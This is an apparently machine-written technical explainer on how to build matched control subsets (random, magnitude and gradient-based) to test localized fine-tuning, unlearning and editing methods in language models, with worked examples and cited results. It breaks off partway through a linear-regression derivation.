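# Random, magnitude and gradient-based parameter subsets as controls for localized interventions

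## What does a localized intervention claim, and what can a control subset show?

A large language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. A localized intervention changes only a small, selected part of these weights. Researchers use such interventions to teach a model a skill, correct a fact, or remove knowledge it should not have. They usually select the weights with a method meant to find the responsible ones. Even if the intervention succeeds, they need a control subset to check whether the method found the right weights. A control subset is an equally large set of weights, chosen without the method's information, that goes through the same intervention.

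### Weights, modules and gradients

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of locating and changing parts of models, divides each layer into two blocks. The attention block brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weight matrices. The feed-forward block, which most papers call the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running sum, the residual stream, which passes to the next layer. Below, "module" means a block or one of the weight matrices inside it.

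Researchers pay special attention to the MLP because many of them think it stores factual knowledge. Its first matrix turns the input into a list of coefficients. Its second matrix has one row for each coefficient, and the MLP's output is the sum of those rows, each multiplied by its coefficient. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in calling these rows value vectors, and treats a fact as encoded by a particular set of them. A method can therefore select single weights, value vectors, heads or whole matrices.

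Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on some data. The gradient of the loss lists a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step moves every weight a small amount in the direction opposite to its slope, and training repeats this step many times. Fine-tuning uses the same process on a smaller data set, starting from a model already trained on a large amount of text. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change.

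Unlearning uses the same machinery to remove something. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, define it as the targeted removal of specific knowledge while all other capabilities survive. The data to remove form the forget set and the rest of the training data form the retain set. In principle one could retrain the model from scratch on the retain set alone, which would achieve the goal by definition, but for a large model this costs far too much. Practical methods adjust the existing model instead, typically with a loss in two parts, which *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) writes as a forget term plus a weighted retain term:

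`loss = forget loss + lambda * retain loss`

Lambda sets how heavily damage to the retained knowledge counts. Improving one term often worsens the other, so an unlearning result needs two scores, one for how much the model forgot and one for how much it kept.

Model editing is the third common use. An edit replaces one fact with another, for example by making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A good edit also holds when the question is rephrased, and it leaves neighbouring facts unchanged.

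### Locating weights, then changing only those

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, call the usual procedure "locate-then-update". Researchers first use a localizer, which is any procedure that scores weights or components by their supposed responsibility for a behaviour, to select the highest-scoring candidates up to a budget, such as one per cent of all weights. They then fine-tune, unlearn or edit within that subset and freeze everything else. The procedure is attractive because, if a skill or fact occupies a small region of the model, a change confined to that region should alter that skill or fact without harming the model's other abilities.

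For interventions that work by gradient steps, the restriction takes one extra multiplication:

`theta_new = theta - eta * (m * g)`

Here theta is the list of all the weights before the step, and theta_new is the list after it. The gradient g and the mask m each have one entry per weight, and every entry of m is either one or zero. The learning rate eta is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. The asterisk multiplies m and g entry by entry, so weights where m is one take their ordinary step and the rest don't change. The budget is the number of ones in m, or their share of all entries.

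Suppose three weights, 0.50, -1.20 and 0.30, have gradient entries 2, -4 and 1. With the mask 1, 0, 1, the masked gradient is 2, 0, 1, and a step with a learning rate of 0.01 gives new weights of 0.48, -1.20 and 0.29. The mask keeps the second weight unchanged even though its gradient entry is the largest in magnitude.

*Raise a Child in Large Language Model* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) uses this form of the step in its own fine-tuning method and distinguishes it from pruning, which deletes weights. With masking, the model still uses all its weights for every prediction, and the gradients of the selected weights depend on the values of the frozen ones. Only the updates are limited to the subset. Most modern optimizers also process the gradient before they take a step, for instance by averaging it over past steps. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) covers that case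 by applying the mask to the optimizer's final step, which also keeps the weights outside the subset frozen.

### Sparsity, allocation and localization

Suppose a localizer selects one per cent of the weights, and fine-tuning only those gives a better model than full fine-tuning. The localizer may have succeeded, as people tend to conclude, but the same result would also follow from two less interesting facts.

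The sparsity claim is that changing few weights may help, whichever weights they are. This is plausible because a large model can easily overfit a small data set, and freezing most of its weights limits how closely it can fit that data and preserves what it learned before. Xu and colleagues defend masked fine-tuning on these grounds. Chen and colleagues suggest that optimization may also become easier when there are fewer weights to adjust.

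The allocation claim is a little more specific. It is that changing weights in certain layers or modules, in certain proportions, helps, but that any weights within each of them would do. For example, a localizer might select mostly weights from the MLPs in the middle of the network. If those MLPs are a good place to fine-tune, the localizer will look good even if its ranking of the individual weights there is random.

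Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, devised a test of whether a pruning method's choice of individual weights matters. They take the mask that marks which weights to keep and shuffle it at random within each layer, which preserves the number of weights kept in that layer. If the network performs as well after the shuffle, the method's choice of individual weights carried no useful information, and a list of per-layer percentages could replace it. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), also on pruning, distinguishes this layer-wise shuffle from a shuffle across the whole network, which preserves only the total number of weights kept. A whole-network shuffle changes both the per-layer counts and the choice of weights within layers, so either change could explain a drop in performance.

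The last of the three claims is the localization claim itself, that these particular weights help more than an equal number of other weights from the same layers and modules would. Developers of localizers generally want to make this claim, and it is the only one that requires the localizer's fine-grained scores to be right.

An invented example shows why the comparison with full fine-tuning cannot separate them. A team wants a model to do better at arithmetic. Full fine-tuning brings it to 70 per cent on a test, and fine-tuning the located one per cent brings it to 78. The team then runs two controls with the same budget. For one, it draws weights at random from the whole model. For the other, a layer-matched random control, it draws them at random but takes as many from each layer and module type as the localizer did. Here are three ways the scores might come out:

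| Weights the team fine-tunes | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Located 1% | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Random 1%, from anywhere | 78 | 71 | 71 |
| Random 1%, layer-matched | 78 | 78 | 72 |

The first two rows are identical in every case, so they cannot distinguish the cases. In case A, sparsity accounts for the whole gain. In case B, a random subset does well only when it has the localizer's allocation, so the gain comes from the allocation. Only case C supports localization. It shows that something finer than the layer and module matters, but not how fine. The useful unit might be a neuron or a value vector, in which case the localizer need not have been right about each weight.

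A control is "matched" only if nothing but the choice of weights differs. Qian and colleagues hold the loss, optimizer, sequence of data batches, budget and evaluation fixed when they compare subsets. Controls can match the located set's allocation across the network more or less closely. Chen and colleagues give their random control the same number of components as the located set and the same ratio of attention to MLP components. This rules out an advantage from favouring one module type, but the located set could still benefit from favouring certain layers. One random draw may happen to be good or bad, so it is weak evidence either way, and the located subset's score is most informative alongside the spread of scores from several draws.

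The same reasoning applies to experiments that delete weights to see what breaks. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compares an intact model with one missing a selected set of weights and one missing a random set, because removing weights from anywhere in a model can cause general damage.

### Storage site and intervention site

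All three claims concern what happens when someone changes the weights. "The model stores this fact here" is a different kind of claim, and the two are easily confused. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) separates them using Causal Tracing, a well-known localizer. Causal Tracing garbles the subject of a prompt so that the model loses the right answer, then restores the model's internal signals at one place at a time and measures how much of the answer's probability comes back. A large recovery at a layer is evidence that the signal there carries the fact. Hase and colleagues argue that whether that layer is also the best one to edit is a separate question.

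Qian and colleagues put the second question into symbols for unlearning. Let J be the score of a finished model, the forgetting it achieved minus the damage to everything else. Let theta_T(m) be the weights after T restricted steps with mask m. The value of the mask as a place to intervene is then

`V(m) = J(theta_T(m))`

and the best intervention site is the mask with the highest V among all those within the budget. Storage appears nowhere in this definition. V depends on the loss, the budget and the number of steps, so the best site can shift when any of these changes, although the unmodified model still stores the fact wherever it did before. Nobody can run every possible mask to the end, which is one reason to use a localizer at all. Its ranking serves as a cheap stand-in for V, on the assumption that the storage site and the best intervention site coincide.

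There are two reasons they might not. First, every block adds its output to a common sum, the residual stream, so a block that plays no part in recalling a fact could still learn to add something that outweighs the recalled answer. Second, weights that store the target fact may also help store many others, so changing them could do more damage than changing weights elsewhere.

The usual argument from editing to localization does not address this gap. Wang and Veitch (2025) set out the argument as a template in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* A researcher picks a candidate location with some heuristic, runs the model on a set of inputs and records its internal representations, then edits the representations at that location and observes the new outputs. If the behaviour changes in the expected way, the researcher counts this as evidence that the location is responsible. The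 strength of this evidence depends on what the same edit would have done elsewhere, but the template does not include that comparison. Hase and colleagues make the more specific objection that a successful edit at the suggested location does not show that edits work better where the localization signal is stronger, that the location is necessary for the change, or that it is the best one available.

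A matched control tests whether the located subset is a special intervention site more directly than it tests whether the knowledge is stored there. If the subset clearly beats its controls, that directly supports it as an intervention site, at least for that loss and budget. It supports the storage claim less strongly, because weights can be convenient to change for other reasons. If the controls do just as well, that casts doubt on the claim that the site is special, but the knowledge may still be stored exactly where the localizer indicated.

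Lee and colleagues point out that a tie could also mean either that the localizer picked the wrong weights or that it picked the right ones and they offer no advantage. To distinguish these cases, Lee and colleagues train the target knowledge into a subset of weights they choose themselves, called an oracle subset. Because they know where the knowledge is from the start, they can rule out a faulty localizer as the explanation.

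### Three families of control

A random control picks weights at random, either from all eligible weights or, in the layer-matched version, within each layer and module type. A magnitude control picks the weights with the largest or smallest absolute values, so it needs no task data. A gradient control ranks weights by a simple score from the gradient of the task loss, so it tests whether an elaborate localizer improves on a quick calculation that also uses the task.

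## How are random, magnitude and gradient subsets drawn?

Nearly all selection rules give each weight a score, sort the weights by score, and set the mask to one for the top k, where k is the budget. The rules differ in how they compute the score, and therefore in the information and computation they need. A random subset can be drawn the same way, with a random number as each weight's score.

An example model with eight weights and a budget of two shows how the rules differ. The table gives each weight's value (theta), its gradient entry on the task data (g), and the absolute value of their product.

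| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| theta | 0.9 | -0.1 | 0.4 | -0.7 | 0.05 | 0.3 | -0.2 | 0.6 |
| g | 0.01 | 0.35 | -0.3 | 0.02 | -0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | -0.25 |
| Size of theta * g | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

### Random subsets

The simplest method draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each weight and selects the weight if the number is below p, the desired share. The number of selected weights therefore matches the budget only approximately. In a model with 490 million weights and a p of 1 per cent, the count averages 4.9 million with a standard deviation of about 2,200, which hardly matters. Relative to its average, the count varies much more within a small tensor (a tensor is one of the arrays, such as a weight matrix, that hold a model's weights). A tensor of 1,000 weights gets 10 on average, but 7 or 13 would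 be unsurprising. To match the budget exactly, one can draw k weights, the budgeted number, from the whole model without replacement.

Another method gives each tensor a fixed quota. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, go through the model tensor by tensor and draw from tensor l, which has n_l weights,

`k_l = floor(p * n_l)`

weights without replacement. Every tensor then contributes almost the same share. Because the quota rounds down, a vector of 900 weights gets nine at a budget of 1 per cent and none at 0.1 per cent, so short vectors drop out entirely at very small budgets. Shared tensors need some care too. The Qwen models in these experiments use one tensor both to read in words and to produce the output, so Adewuyi and colleagues draw one mask for it and apply that mask in both places.

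Neither method reproduces the localizer's allocation. A layer-matched draw does, because it takes its quotas from the localizer:

`k_l = number of weights the localizer selected in tensor l`

A layer-matched random draw amounts to shuffling the localizer's mask within each tensor, the test Frankle and colleagues devised for pruning. Suppose weights 1 to 4 in the example form one layer, weights 5 to 8 form another, and a localizer picks weights 5 and 7. An unrestricted random draw can return any of 28 pairs. A draw with equal quotas must take one weight from each layer, which leaves 16 pairs. A layer-matched draw must take both weights from the second layer, which leaves 6 pairs, including the localizer's own.

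Drawing a random subset requires no data or gradients, and anyone with the random seed can reproduce it. Using the subsets takes more compute, because each draw needs its own training run. Adewuyi and colleagues trained with 20 masks at a budget of 1 per cent, and with five masks per budget when they varied the budget.

### How much do random subsets overlap?

The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of weights in both subsets divided by the number in at least one. Take two random subsets that each contain a share p of N weights. Each weight in the first subset has a probability p of also being in the second, so on average they have p * pN weights in common. Together they cover pN + pN - p²N weights. Dividing the first number by the second gives

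`expected overlap = p^2 * N / (2p * N - p^2 * N) = p / (2 - p)`

At a budget of 1 per cent this is about 0.005, and at 10 per cent about 0.053. Adewuyi and colleagues measured 0.00503 between their 1 per cent masks on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The formula divides one average by another, which is accurate for large models but not for tiny ones. When each draw picks two weights out of eight, it gives 0.143, while the exact average over all pairs of draws is 5/28, or about 0.179.

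The derivation needs only one of the subsets to be random, so it also gives the expected overlap between a located subset and its random control. At a budget of 10 per cent, the control contains about a tenth of the located weights, which has little effect on the comparison. Lee and colleagues used a budget of 80 per cent when they reran the localizer WAGLE on single weights. At that budget, the control contains about four fifths of the located weights, and the Jaccard overlap is 0.67. A tie at 80 per cent is weaker evidence against a localizer than a tie at 1 per cent, because the two subsets are mostly the same.

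The expected overlap between a layer-matched random control and the located subset depends on the share of each tensor that the localizer selects. If it selects half of one matrix, the control will on average include half of those selected weights, however small the total budget is. Experimenters can avoid this overlap by drawing the control only from weights outside the located subset.

The formula also gives a baseline for comparing two localizers. Qian and colleagues selected subsets of equal size for two unlearning losses, NPO and its simplified version SimNPO, which both train the model to make its old answers to the forget set less likely. Each subset contained about six million weights out of billions in the model, so random subsets would have a Jaccard overlap below 0.01. The overlap was 0.143, which is far above chance but still means that most of the weights in each subset were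 missing from the other.

### Magnitude subsets

A magnitude control scores each weight by its absolute value, `|theta_j|`. It uses only the stored weights and takes one pass through them to find the cut-off. In the example, the largest two are weights 1 and 4, and the smallest two are weights 5 and 2.

The magnitude rule comes from pruning, where Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018, *SNIP*) describe it as the popular criterion. It treats weights below a threshold as redundant. The same idea can justify changing either the largest weights, because they have the most influence on the output, or the smallest, because the model's existing abilities should depend on them least.

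Results can depend heavily on whether a magnitude subset contains the largest or the smallest weights. *GaLLoP* (Choudhary, Sulaiman and colleagues, 2025) tested both on Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, with eight reasoning data sets and four budgets. Accuracy stayed at 3 to 4 per cent when the largest weights were fine-tuned, no better than without fine-tuning, but reached roughly 50 to 70 per cent on the training task with the smallest. A study that reports a "magnitude" baseline should therefore state which weights it used. *WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the weights that magnitude pruning would keep, which are the largest. If these are as hard to train in unlearning as they were in *GaLLoP*'s fine-tuning, a localizer can beat that baseline easily.

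Some layers also have larger weights throughout than others. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr point out that normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, affect the scale of the weights. A single ranking across the whole model can therefore select mostly from a few layers for reasons unrelated to the task. Ranking the weights within each tensor, and selecting as many from each as the localizer did, removes this effect.

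Jia and colleagues include a related pruning method, Wanda, as a baseline. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input. This requires some data and a forward pass, but no gradients.

A magnitude score is easily confused with the size of a weight's change during an earlier fine-tuning run:

`change_j = |theta_after_j - theta_before_j|`

Computing this score requires fine-tuning the full model, recording how far each weight moved, restoring the original weights, and then training again with only the furthest-moving weights free to change. Choudhary and colleagues object that methods which begin with full fine-tuning defeat the purpose of fine-tuning only a few weights. The score also uses a whole training run on the task, so it is better seen as a localizer than as an uninformed control. The table of eight weights is not enough to compute it, because theta and g describe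 only the start of the run.

After one step of plain gradient descent, each weight has moved by the learning rate times `|g_j|`, so ranking weights by how far they moved gives the same order as ranking them by gradient magnitude. Adam, the most common optimizer, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so its first step moves almost every weight by the same distance and the ranking information is lost. The changes in the weights provide information beyond a single gradient only after a longer run.

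### Gradient subsets

The simplest gradient control scores each weight by `|g_j|`, the absolute value of its average gradient over a sample of task data. This requires a forward and a backward pass through the sample, plus memory for one number per weight. Choudhary and colleagues list several fine-tuning methods, including SIFT, SAFT and SMT, that choose weights by gradient size before training. In the example, this method selects weights 5 and 7.

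For one small step of plain gradient descent, this is the best possible choice. To a first approximation, a masked step lowers the loss by

`eta * sum over j of (m_j * g_j^2)`

where eta is the learning rate and m the mask. The sum is largest when the mask selects the largest gradients. The next table shows how much of the loss reduction from an unmasked step each pair in the example would achieve.

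| Rule | Weights it picks | Share of the full step's loss reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Largest magnitude | 1 and 4 | 0.04% |
| Smallest magnitude | 2 and 5 | 65% |
| Gradient size | 5 and 7 | 76% |
| Size of theta * g | 3 and 8 | 13% |
| Random, on average | any two | 25% |

The smallest weights do well here because weight 5 happens to have both the smallest value and the largest gradient. The figures also apply only to the first step. Gradients change during training, so a subset that starts slowly may catch up.

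The SNIP score, `|theta_j * g_j|`, estimates how much deleting weight j would change the loss. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr introduced it for pruning networks before training. They multiply each weight by a factor c_j, where c_j = 1 keeps the weight and c_j = 0 removes it. Measuring every deletion directly would take one pass over the data per weight, so they instead compute the slope of the loss with respect to each c_j at c_j = 1. A single forward and backward pass gives this slope for all weights. By the chain rule, the slope is theta_j * g_j, and *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes the score in this form. The original version also divides by the sum of all the scores, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

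In the example, the SNIP score picks weights 3 and 8, neither of which the plain gradient rule picks. Weight 5 has the steepest slope, but its value is only 0.05, so deleting it would change the loss by about 0.04, compared with about 0.15 for weight 8. The plain gradient measures how much the loss responds to a change of fixed size in a weight, whereas the SNIP score measures how much the loss depends on the weight's current value. The plain gradient seems more relevant for a control in a fine-tuning experiment, but many localizers are closer to the SNIP score.

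Choudhary and colleagues go the opposite way from SNIP and divide by the weight's size:

`score_j = |g_j| / (|theta_j| + epsilon)`

Epsilon, about 10^-8, prevents division by zero. The score favours small weights with steep slopes, on the theory that changing them helps the task and does little harm elsewhere. In the example, it picks weights 5 and 2.

**The diagonal Fisher score.** Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021), in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, start from how much the model's predicted probabilities shift when its weights change slightly. For small changes the answer depends on the Fisher information matrix, which has a row and a column for every weight. For the model in their main language experiments, with 330 million weights, the matrix would have about 10^17 entries. They therefore keep only its diagonal, which has one number per weight:

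`F_j = average over examples i of (g_ij)^2`

Here g_ij is the derivative, with respect to weight j, of the log-probability the model gives to an answer on example i. In the standard version, the answer comes from the model's own predictions. The "empirical" version uses the correct answer from the data set. It usually takes less compute, and Sung and colleagues found that it worked about as well. Their method, FISH Mask, selects the k weights with the highest scores and keeps the same mask throughout training, in some cases for more than 100,000 steps.

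Squaring the gradient gives the same ranking as taking its absolute value when there is only one example, but with several examples the ranking can depend on whether the squaring comes before or after the averaging. Suppose the gradient in the example is an average over two task examples, and that weight 6 has slopes of 0.9 and -0.7 on them. Its average slope is only 0.1 because the two nearly cancel, but its Fisher score, the average of the squared slopes, is 0.65. If every other weight has the same slope on both examples, weight 5 scores 0.64 and weight 7 scores 0.25, so the top two weights by Fisher score are 6 and 5. The Fisher score can therefore be high for weights that matter to individual examples even when their slopes have opposite signs. Computing it requires squaring each example's gradient before averaging, while ordinary training code returns only the average over a batch.

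When a task requires a new output layer, FISH Mask always includes that layer in the subset, so a random control should include it too. Sung and colleagues report FISH Mask budgets as "mask sparsity", the percentage of weights that training updates. But Adewuyi and colleagues use "sparsity" for the percentage that stays frozen, so their 99 per cent sparsity is a budget of 1 per cent.

**Integrated gradients.** The scores so far use slopes at the model's current weights only, and this can mislead. Imagine a model with one weight w and the loss (w - 1)², trained until w equals 1. The slope there is zero, so the plain gradient, SNIP and Fisher scores are all zero, yet deleting the weight would raise the loss from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients avoid the problem by averaging the slope along a path from zero to the current value:

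`IG_j = theta_j * average of g_j(a * theta) for a from 0 to 1`

In this formula, g_j(a * theta) is the slope for weight j with all the weights multiplied by a. In the one-weight model, the average slope and the score are both -1, which is exactly the loss with the weight minus the loss without it. With many weights, the scores add up to the loss of the full model minus the loss with all its weights at zero.

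In practice, researchers approximate the average using several points along the path. Each point needs its own forward and backward pass, so a score with 20 points takes about 20 times as much compute as a plain gradient. A large model with all its weights shrunk towards zero also produces nonsense, so gradients from that part of the path may reveal little about the real model. Researchers more often apply the method to the activation of a single neuron, scaling it up from zero while keeping the weights fixed, as the knowledge neurons localizer does to find facts.

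### Why a plain gradient is the closest rival of WAGLE and MemFlex

WAGLE, a localizer for unlearning, extends the SNIP score. Jia and colleagues consider what happens to the forget loss if one weight changes slightly in proportion to its value. The direct effect is theta_j * f_j, where f_j is the slope of the forget loss. They also require that the model still minimize the retain loss, so the weights have to readjust after the change, and the readjustment affects the forget loss as well. An exact calculation would need the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the retain loss. Jia and colleagues replace it with a single constant, gamma, and arrive at

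`S_j = theta_j * f_j - (1/gamma) * r_j * f_j`

where r_j is the slope of the retain loss. They rank the weights by the absolute value of S_j, select the top ones, and run the unlearning method on those alone. The extra cost over a SNIP subset is one more gradient, on the retain set.

The score can also be written as f_j * (theta_j - r_j/gamma), so a larger gamma reduces the effect of the retain slope r_j. The g row of the example can serve as the forget gradient, with gamma set to 1 and a retain slope of 0.4 for weight 7, 0.5 for weight 8 and zero for the rest. The absolute score of weight 7 then rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and that of weight 8 falls from 0.15 to 0.025. WAGLE therefore picks weights 7 and 3, where SNIP picked 8 and 3.

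In their experiments, Jia and colleagues set gamma to 10^4 for removing the Harry Potter books from a model and to 10^6 for reducing toxic output. At those settings the retain term is negligible unless a weight's retain slope is at least thousands of times its value, so WAGLE is practically the SNIP score on the forget loss. They set gamma to 10^-6 for TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. The retain term then outweighs the other term wherever the retain slope exceeds a millionth of the weight's value, and for such weights the score is roughly the product of the two gradients. Because the ranking uses absolute values, it doesn't distinguish weights on which the two losses agree from weights on which they conflict.

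MemFlex, which Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, propose, also starts from two gradients. For each item in the forget set, it replaces the correct answer with a random one and computes the gradient of the loss. It does this five times and averages the results. The same procedure on the retain set gives a second gradient. For each module i, MemFlex then compares the two and selects the module if

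`cosine(forget gradient_i, retain gradient_i) < mu  and  size(forget gradient_i) > sigma`

The cosine is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first condition is meant to avoid modules where unlearning would disturb retained knowledge, and the second to find modules where unlearning requires large changes. Tian and colleagues set mu between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on the model and task. This limit is lenient because it excludes only modules whose two gradients lie within about 16 to 23 degrees of each other. Selection may therefore depend mostly on gradient size. MemFlex also has no fixed budget, since the thresholds determine how many modules it selects. The budget for a matched control therefore has to be set from the modules MemFlex selected.

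Qian and colleagues build their Intervention Score from gradients too. They take the first step the unlearning loss would make, restrict it to one group of weights, and use gradients to predict how that step would affect four kinds of data: the forget set, the retain set, other behaviour to protect, and neutral text. The score is

`(forgetting - worst damage) / (neutral effect + epsilon)`

where the worst damage is the larger of the predicted harms to retained and protected behaviour, or zero if the step harms neither.

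All three methods start with the gradient of a loss on the forget data and add something to it. A random control tests each method only as a whole. If the located subset beats it, the added parts may be responsible, or the plain gradient may have been enough. A subset chosen by ranking weights by `|f_j|` or `|theta_j * f_j|` can separate these possibilities, because it uses the same forget data without the additions. Computing the Jaccard overlap between this subset and the located one before any training is also useful. If the overlap is close to 1, the added parts have barely changed the selection, and the two subsets will probably perform alike.

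The closest control depends on the localizer. The Activations localizer, as Lee and colleagues describe it, scores each value vector by multiplying the average size of its coefficient by the vector's length, then normalizes the scores within each layer. It uses no gradients, so the closest simple control would be a magnitude control that ranks value vectors by their length.

### Units of selection

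The rules above select single weights, but a subset can also consist of larger units, such as value vectors, attention heads or entire layers. WAGLE scores single weights and MemFlex scores modules. Qian and colleagues select columns of the MLP's second matrix, which are the value vectors. Depending on how the software stores the matrix, these vectors can also be its rows.

To score a larger unit, one can add up or average the scores of its weights. Suppose the eight weights form four neurons of two consecutive weights each, so the budget of two covers one neuron. The sums of `|g|` are 0.36, 0.32, 0.9 and 0.75, so the third neuron (weights 5 and 6) is selected. Weight 6 is selected only because it shares a neuron with weight 5, while weight 7 stays frozen despite having the second-largest gradient.

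A localizer and its control need to select the same unit, such as whole value vectors or single weights, because training the same number of weights can permit very different changes. If the mask frees a whole value vector, training can replace everything that vector adds to the output. If the same number of weights is scattered over the model, training can slightly alter thousands of value vectors but can't replace any of them. So if a selected set of value vectors beat a random set of single weights, the advantage could come from training whole vectors rather than from which vectors the localizer selected.

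Large units also make random controls more variable. Two random draws of millions of single weights differ in almost every weight, but they have nearly the same allocation and the same mix of large and small values. Drawing three layers at random from 32 may produce a very different intervention each time, so it takes more draws to learn what a typical random subset can do. When units differ in size, the budget should be measured in weights, since one MLP matrix can contain many times as many weights as an attention head. Qian and colleagues avoid this problem because all their columns within a model have the same length.

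Localizers may need to be altered before they can be compared on the same unit. Lee and colleagues use value vectors throughout, so they average WAGLE's single-weight scores over each vector. For MemFlex, they apply the two conditions to each vector's gradients and tune the thresholds until about 10 per cent of the vectors pass. They acknowledge that these versions may not reflect the original designs. Averaging could weaken WAGLE because positive and negative scores within a vector can cancel out, whereas the original ranks each weight by absolute value. Their rerun with single weights is therefore a useful check, despite its large budget.

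### What each control holds fixed

All the controls in the table below have the same budget and unit as the located subset. Magnitude and gradient controls can also match its allocation across tensors, if one ranks the weights within each tensor and selects as many as the localizer did there.

| Control | Information it needs | What it holds fixed besides budget and unit | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
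| Random, whole model | A random seed | Nothing further | Allocation and choice of weights |
| Random, equal quotas | A random seed | An equal share of every tensor | Choice of weights within tensors; the localizer's allocation may differ |
| Random, layer-matched | A seed and the localizer's counts | The localizer's allocation | Choice of weights within each layer and module |
| Largest or smallest magnitude | The weights' values | One end of the size ranking | Allocation and relevance to the task |
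| Gradient size | One gradient on the task data | The task data and a preference for steep slopes | Allocation, weight size and anything the localizer adds to the gradient |
| SNIP score | One gradient and the weights' values | The task data and a preference for weights whose deletion would change the loss | Allocation and anything the localizer adds to this score |
| Diagonal Fisher score | A separate gradient for each example | The task data and a preference for weights that affect individual examples | Allocation, weight size and whether the examples agree on a direction |

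## Why can a random subset of weights learn a task?

Xu and Zhang (2024) showed in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* that training a random subset of weights can match full fine-tuning if the learning rate is suitable. Researchers had previously treated random masks mainly as a baseline that they expected to lose. Xu and Zhang tested three sizes of Meta's OPT language models on 11 data sets covering classification, multiple choice and questions about a passage. They trained each model on 1,000 examples per data set. For each budget of trainable weights, they tried six learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.1 and kept the best. The table gives the average test score over the 11 data sets.

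| Weights trained | OPT-125m | OPT-1.3b | OPT-13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.36 | 70.16 | 75.82 |
| Random 0.1% | 62.06 | 70.88 | 75.83 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.59 | 70.34 | 76.06 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.03 | 66.68 | 75.15 |

Training only 0.001 per cent of the weights brought the largest model within a point of full fine-tuning but left the smallest more than five points below it. This may be partly because 0.001 per cent is about 130,000 weights in the largest model but only 1,250 in the smallest.

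Small differences between these averages mean little. On the CB data set, OPT-13b scored 89.3 when 10 per cent of its weights were trained and 76.2 when 5 per cent were, and a difference that size moves the average by more than a point. On some data sets, training also hardly changes the score. OPT-125m scored between 51.2 and 51.5 on ReCoRD at every random budget, and at the smallest budget the best learning rate was 0.000001, at which the weights barely move. SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, is more informative. The smallest model's score fell from 62.4 with full fine-tuning to 41.9 with 0.001 per cent of its weights trained, while the largest model's score fell only from 87.3 to 86.0.

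Xu and Zhang drew their random subsets only from the query and value matrices, two of the weight matrices in each attention block. They took this choice from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the model and adds a small trainable correction to selected matrices. The results therefore show that random weights from sensibly chosen matrices can learn these tasks, but weights from elsewhere might do worse. In a smaller test on an image model, Xu and Zhang drew from the MLP layers instead. On satellite photographs, training 1 per cent of those weights gave 96.5 per cent accuracy, against 96.7 for full fine-tuning, and training 0.01 per cent gave 93.3.

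### Smaller subsets need higher learning rates

When all of OPT-13b's weights were trained, the best learning rate was 0.000001 or 0.00001, depending on the data set. When only 0.001 per cent of the weights were trained, it was 0.1 on nine of the 11 data sets, a rate at which the other methods quickly diverged. Since 0.1 was the highest rate tried, a higher one might have worked better. Adewuyi and colleagues saw a similar rise when they trained random subsets by reinforcement learning. The next table shows their rates for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights alongside the most common best rate for OPT-13b.

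| Budget | 1 / budget | OPT-13b | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Down to a budget of 0.1 per cent, both columns rise in proportion to 1 / budget. A small example shows why. Suppose a model has 100 weights, all starting at zero, and its output is their sum. The target output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. If all the weights can change, each needs to move by 0.01, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 reaches the target in one step. If only four can change, each needs to move by 0.25. At the same learning rate, the first step closes 4 per cent of the gap, and it takes 113 steps to come within 1 per cent of the target. At a rate of 0.25, the four weights reach the target in one step. The full model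 could not use that rate, because its output would jump to 25 and the error would keep growing.

Xu and Zhang prove a general version for linear regression with many more weights than examples. Let X be a table with one row for each of n examples and one column for each weight, y the list of targets, and M a matrix with the mask on its diagonal. The loss is

`L(w) = ||y - X M w||^2 / (2n)`

Its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is

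`H = M X^T X M / n`

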